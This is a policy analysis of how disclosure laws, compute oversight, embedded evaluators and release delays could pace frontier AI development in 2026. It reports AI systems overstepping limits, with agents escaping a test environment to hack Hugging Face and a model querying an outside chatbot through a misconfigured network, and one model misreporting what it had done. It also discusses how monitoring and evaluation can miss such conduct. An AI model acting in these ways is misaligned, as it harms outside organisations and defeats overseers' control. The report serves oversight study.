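# How Far Disclosure Rules and Limits on Computing Power Can Slow Frontier AI When Open Models Spread

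## What it means to slow AI development without halting it

Slowing AI development means making more capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would, while companies continue to build them. The two main instruments a government can use to do this without a ban are disclosure rules and compute oversight. Disclosure rules require developers to tell the public, a regulator or an auditor about their models, tests, incidents or safety plans. Compute oversight means reporting, monitoring or limiting the chips and computing power used for AI. Both instruments apply to the few leading companies, but others can follow those companies cheaply and outside the rules, because researchers publish their methods and some developers release whole models for anyone to download. How much delay can the two instruments produce under these conditions, and would that delay be useful to anyone?

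### Compute, models and the measurement of progress

AI companies use computing power, or compute, for training, experiments and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. The largest part of training has usually been pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test a new design, data mixture or training method before committing to a full-size run. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Training and experiments make up research compute, as opposed to the compute that serves customers. This distinction is becoming less clear, because a company whose models write its code and run its experiments uses inference to do research.

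Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six FLOP per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute over time. If better methods cut the requirement to a third in a year, to take an invented figure, a developer the next year would need only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an equally good model. A fixed legal limit in FLOP would then allow more capable models every year.

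A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, whether or not the public can use it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse or withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. To compare models, researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks (standard tests). The ECI places old and new models on one scale, even if they were never run on the same tests, so researchers can estimate how many months one group of models trails another.

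### Halting, pacing and two other kinds of delay

Public debate often conflates four things. A halt stops developers from training more capable models, either permanently or until they meet some condition. Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast capabilities advance. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence within a given jurisdiction. A release delay withholds an existing model from the public while the developer's staff can use it. A delay in spread slows the followers but not the leaders, for instance through export controls on chips or action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

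Companies announce these measures together, so the differences between them are easy to miss. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, which is pacing. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists among the company's other steps a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. That is a release delay, which on its own would not stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model to develop the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for tighter export controls on China, which would delay spread.

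The value of a slowdown depends on the delay at the frontier, meaning how much later the leading developers reach a given capability because of the rule, and on the followers' lag. That lag can be measured in two ways. A follower that is now where the leader was eight months ago has a calendar lag of eight months. Its catch-up time is how long it would take to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. This is also eight months if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did over the same stretch. At half that speed it is sixteen months, and at double that speed, which is possible where copying is easier than inventing, it is four.

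Suppose a rule holds the leading developers back by *D* months, and the best developer outside the rule would have reached the same capability *L* months after the leaders' original date. The capability then first appears min(*D*, *L*) months late, which is the most time society can gain. If *D* is twelve and *L* is eight, the capability arrives eight months late. The formula treats *D* and *L* as independent, but a follower that learns from the leaders' papers and models will slow down somewhat when they do, which increases *L*. The delay helps only if people use it for work that needs time, such as safety research or passing a law.

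### How pacing became a live proposal in 2026

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that he thought a pause made little sense then because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so safety researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

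Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces several events that changed the discussion. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

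A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for Washington's help in building the means to slow down if necessary. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated, but they do not ask anyone to change speed now.

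Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gives the first count as 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. One early tally matched the names against staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small minorities, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees think. It matters because its signers include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, was notably absent.

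Amodei went further on 12 September, when he called for an actual slowdown in his first essay. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

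His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

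The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November with five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. The first is risk assessments, which Parekh reports would be required whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. The second is mandatory testing and auditing by government or licensed third parties, who could block internal training as well as release. The third is embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The fifth would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

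Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for capabilities research on later models, though safety and security work may continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure on the company. Parekh adds that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

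OpenAI has moved in the same direction. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On the day Amodei's second essay was published, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people, and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before progress past each successive threshold. The limits would evolve over time, which Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes amounts to no limits at all.

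The stronger alternative in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban.

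The bill's definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On a plain reading, the first part could include models already in use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's support in Congress as unclear.

### The main positions

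Supporters of a halt argue that slower development still leads towards an unknown danger. More than 50,000 people have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reproduces the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long concerned with human extinction from AI, complains that the July letter is too mild about a technology that some experts give a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He says engineers who thought a bridge was that dangerous would close it.

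Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates how long Anthropic's policy would delay AI development. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of control, and nothing advances during each wait, the policy's 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. The same calculation with Amodei's proposed legal wait gives 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of his "extra year or two". Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers would keep working with older models while they waited. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do, but other writers who fear AI catastrophe disagree.

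Supporters of pacing believe that developers can make AI safe if they have enough time, or at least that governments should be able to give them more time. They disagree about when to slow down. Before the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force a slowdown, but he wanted the tools ready and wanted companies that failed safety requirements to stop training until they passed. Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws call coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. As the introduction to the Institute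 for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* notes, much of the argument is now about whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

The objection about China starts from the same competitive pressure that the July signatories describe. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the lead passes to developers under an authoritarian government, and dangerous systems get built anyway. Amodei accepts this as an argument against a halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, but not against pacing. In passages discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he replies that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that export controls can help preserve it. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker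 Nvidia, who has a long-running quarrel with Amodei over China and open source, dissented.

A fourth group may want AI to slow down but does not trust the companies to set the speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere and that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and could be dropped once it got in the way. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who are effective because the state requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that without this legal force, the industry would capture its monitors, much as Arthur Andersen failed to check Enron as its auditor. He wrote before the November essay, in which Amodei asks for testers with legal power to block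 training, for federal law that leaves states free to go further, and for companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Those requests meet part of Karpf's objection, but he also argues that the industry should not shape the rules it will live under, which applies to these requests too.

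## What disclosure rules require and how they could slow a developer

Three American states and the European Union require the developers of the most capable models to disclose information about them. None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance, so any delay has to come from the work of disclosure or from what people do with the information.

### Who must disclose what, and when

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety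 and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The framework has to cover the thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk and the decision to release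 a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses them. It must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments for each new frontier model it releases, but it can wait until release day to do so.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated accounts of these incidents in annual reports.

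New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register. From 1 January 2027, no such developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contact people, and neither state's act sets out safety grounds for rejecting one. A developer without a current statement is liable for $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

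Illinois is also the only one of the three to require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can read the unredacted documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to verification. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own framework, but does not judge whether the framework is strict enough.

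The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and larger fines. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, which none of the state laws allows.

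| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No |
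| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Open-weight models and models kept inside a company

None of the state laws exempts open-weight models. They define deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights online. Crowell & Moring add that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American business.

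The thresholds leave larger gaps. A developer that gives its model away may never earn $500 million, in which case it must provide only a basic transparency report and incident reports. A developer that trains with less than 10²⁶ operations has no obligations. Someone who downloads a frontier model and strips out its safeguards also appears to fall outside the state laws, because to count as a frontier developer they must themselves have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. The EU exempts open-source developers from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

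Supporters of pacing worry about internal models that help build their successors, but models that a company uses only internally get less public scrutiny than released ones. The state laws cover them through the framework, the quarterly summaries and the incident reports. But they don't require a transparency report until a model is deployed, so a company could use one for months to write code and run experiments without telling the public that it exists. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

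### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

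The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

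The Accord has auditors start a year before Illinois does, but it sets no deadline for them to finish, and a company that misses a date breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

### How disclosure could cause delay

Disclosure rules could slow a developer most simply by adding work. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes up more than sixty pages. But no state law makes a developer wait between finishing such a document and releasing the model, or stop training the next model in the meantime. If compliance used 2% of a company's research effort (an invented figure), a year's progress would take 12/0.98 months, or about a week longer. The actual delay may be shorter, since lawyers and safety staff can do much of the work.

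Real measurements of any slowdown will take time, because California's law has applied for only eleven months and the New York and Illinois duties have not begun. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That is a large budget, but we cannot infer from it whether any research will be delayed as a result.

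A published framework could cause a longer delay, because all three states make it an offence for a large developer to break its own, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. If a company trained a model past a certain capability after promising not to do so without better security, the attorney general could sue. However, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in this group and far less for the leaders. A company can also replace its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such revisions are normal. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since vague promises are harder to violate. This route seems sound in principle, but evidence that it has delayed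 a model is lacking.

Reports of safety failures have a better record of slowing developers. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped to persuade Amodei that AI had to slow down, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic later postponed its next pre-training run, and OpenAI's training delay in September also followed a safety failure. Companies have also delayed the release of finished models after poor test results. It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's delay was due to the attack, because Amodei was also worried about the speed of recent progress. Still, information about a failure at one company contributed to a slowdown at another.

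State law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the attack and that the economic damage was minimal. The remaining ground for requiring a report is a clause covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents' behaviour qualified. If it did not, the rules left the most influential disclosure of the year to the company's discretion.

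Disclosure could also slow a developer through the courts or the market. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an attorney general can check a published report against the facts. Business customers might avoid a developer with a poor record, but there is little evidence yet that safety reports change what they buy.

Finally, governments may use the information to write stricter rules. California can send incident reports to the legislature and the federal government. New York's new office can require further kinds of reporting by regulation, without a new act. Interest in verification is already spreading. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. But this route is slow. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028,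 whereas Amodei's September warning concerned only the next six to twelve months.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers write most of the disclosures these laws require, based on what they chose to examine. Embedded evaluators are meant to provide the information these disclosures miss. With employee-like access, they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff directly.

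Testing a finished model from outside is a poor substitute for disclosure. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, mainly through the interface that customers use (METR, 2026). The tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this conclusion partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

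Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests just before release miss important risks. Some of the worst losses of control could happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and is moving into embedded evaluation, says tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because that problem arose much earlier in development.

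Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluators find anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its first public account had been incomplete, although the company seems to have been trying to be open.

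METR's team began work inside Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Funding is another weak point. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its part in the work while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better.

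Amodei models these evaluators on bank supervisors, who work on site at the largest banks and whose agencies can restrict a bank's business as well as fine it. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its management and controls, and the cap lasted until 2025. This is about as close as any industry has come to having supervisors control its pace. Supervisors achieve less when they have access but don't act firmly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to get the problems fixed.

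Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with banks fails entirely, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this before the October arrangement, which gave METR more access and freedom to publish but not the power to make Anthropic stop, which would have to come from legislation.

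### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report is a useful test of how much an expert outsider can learn from a written disclosure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

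Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from sufficient to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of only the public material would have formed too favourable a view.

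METR had much better access for its next review, on the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so we cannot attribute the difference to access alone. Still, a pacing rule would depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and here the company and a well-informed outsider could disagree about that.

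### Does disclosure set any speed?

The strongest objection to relying on disclosure is that a company can report everything accurately and still go as fast as it likes. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which companies must tell investors the facts but regulators do not judge whether the shares are a good purchase. New York's legislators considered going further. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. The maximum fines also fell, from the $10 million and $30 million given in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* to $1 million and $3 million. The final act also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections,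 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Supporters reply that a pacing rule can work only if someone can check it, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. This seems right. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, an outsider would need to know when training finished, which teams used the model afterwards and what they used it for.

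Current laws do not require developers to report this information. The state transparency reports must give a model's release date but not the date training ended, and the laws require no figures on compute or on how much of the research is done by AI systems. The EU comes closer, because its regulators can request documentation on the compute and time used for training. A pacing law would therefore need its own reporting duties, and probably on-site evaluators. The existing laws would still help, because they give state agencies staff, contacts at each company and some experience with the subject.

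### Which disclosures help rivals

Disclosure can also reduce the time gained from a slowdown. If the leading companies have to reveal how they train their models, followers will catch up sooner. In the earlier formula, this reduces *L*, even if the rule causes no delay *D* at the frontier.

Rivals gain the most from learning a developer's methods, which is also why published research matters so much to followers. A new training technique can save a competitor months of failed experiments. Compute figures reveal less, but they show how large an investment a given result takes. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Test results can show rivals that an approach works before they have tried it, though once a model is on the market, they can measure most of its abilities themselves.

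Incident reports and safety tests usually reveal much less. Knowing that agents broke out of a test environment does not teach anyone to train better agents, and it may persuade other companies to check their own. Exceptions include details of an unpatched security flaw or of how to evade a company's monitoring, but these help attackers more than competitors. The state laws already let companies redact trade secrets and security information from published documents if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. A separate proposal to make companies publish their safety research raises some of the same concerns.

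The hardest case is information about how much AI speeds up a company's own research. Regulators need it to enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, but rivals would like to use it to plan their own research. The company could give it confidentially to a regulator or an embedded evaluator, who would publish only the conclusion. The public would then have to trust the judgement of whoever reviewed it, so it would matter a great deal who pays the reviewers and who can dismiss them.

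## Why delaying a release differs from delaying development

In 2026 the US government and AI companies delayed the release of several frontier models, usually by a few weeks. Most of these delays kept customers from using a model while its developer continued working on the next one. The new capability existed just as early, but fewer people could use it.

### Models that reached the public late

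On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut both models down for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The models returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

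During that time, no customer could use or misuse either model, and Anthropic lost whatever income the models would have earned. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it affected research a little. But it applied to two existing models and did not forbid Anthropic from training a successor, so it probably had little effect on the next generation.

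Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Altman objected in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew. The restriction lasted less than ten weeks and had ended by 1 September, when Seetharaman of Reuters described GPT-5.6 Sol as the most advanced OpenAI model available to the public.

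Restricting GPT-5.6's customers did not stop OpenAI from using its own models, and could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which started inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key role.

President Trump's June executive order called for a more regular, voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that, after the Anthropic and GPT-5.6 cases, the result is a licensing system in practice.

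How much a 30-day government review delays a release depends on when it starts. If a company hands over the model only after finishing its own checks, the release is delayed by the full 30 days. If officials test the model while the company is still doing its own checks, the review may add almost nothing. For example, OpenAI had tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous cyber capabilities by 7 August, and released it 27 days later. A 30-day review starting on 7 August would have added three days. Outsiders cannot tell how the reviews work in practice, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Whenever the review starts, the developer can train its next model while it is under way.

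In the last case, OpenAI itself made the decision, cancelling the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

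After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for something better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI probably lost little revenue, since it had launched three other GPT-6 models in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The cancellation also did not end the line of research. According to Zeff, OpenAI turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. That work may have taken some effort away from improving their capabilities.

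### When OpenAI slowed training as well

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets separate requirements for release and development. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

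GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it would both slow the model's development and test it further before release. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

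By then the Hugging Face attack had interrupted training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

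Some of the new safeguards use compute for as long as they are in place. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, this would reduce the amount of monitored work by about a sixth.

A second interruption came in September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

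The two pauses total about 25 days. That figure only roughly indicates how much later OpenAI's next models arrived, because the largest run waited longer and some other research continued. Unlike the government's restrictions on customers, though, the pauses did delay development.

| Model | Dates in 2026 | Delay for customers | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Probably small |
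| GPT-5.6 | Late June to 1 September at the latest | Under ten weeks, for customers without approval | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | Up to 27 days after the announcement | Two-week pause; largest run on hold until 28 August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled 28 September; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Perhaps a month | None known from the cancellation; separate halt from 20 September to 1 October |

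### How research continues while a model waits

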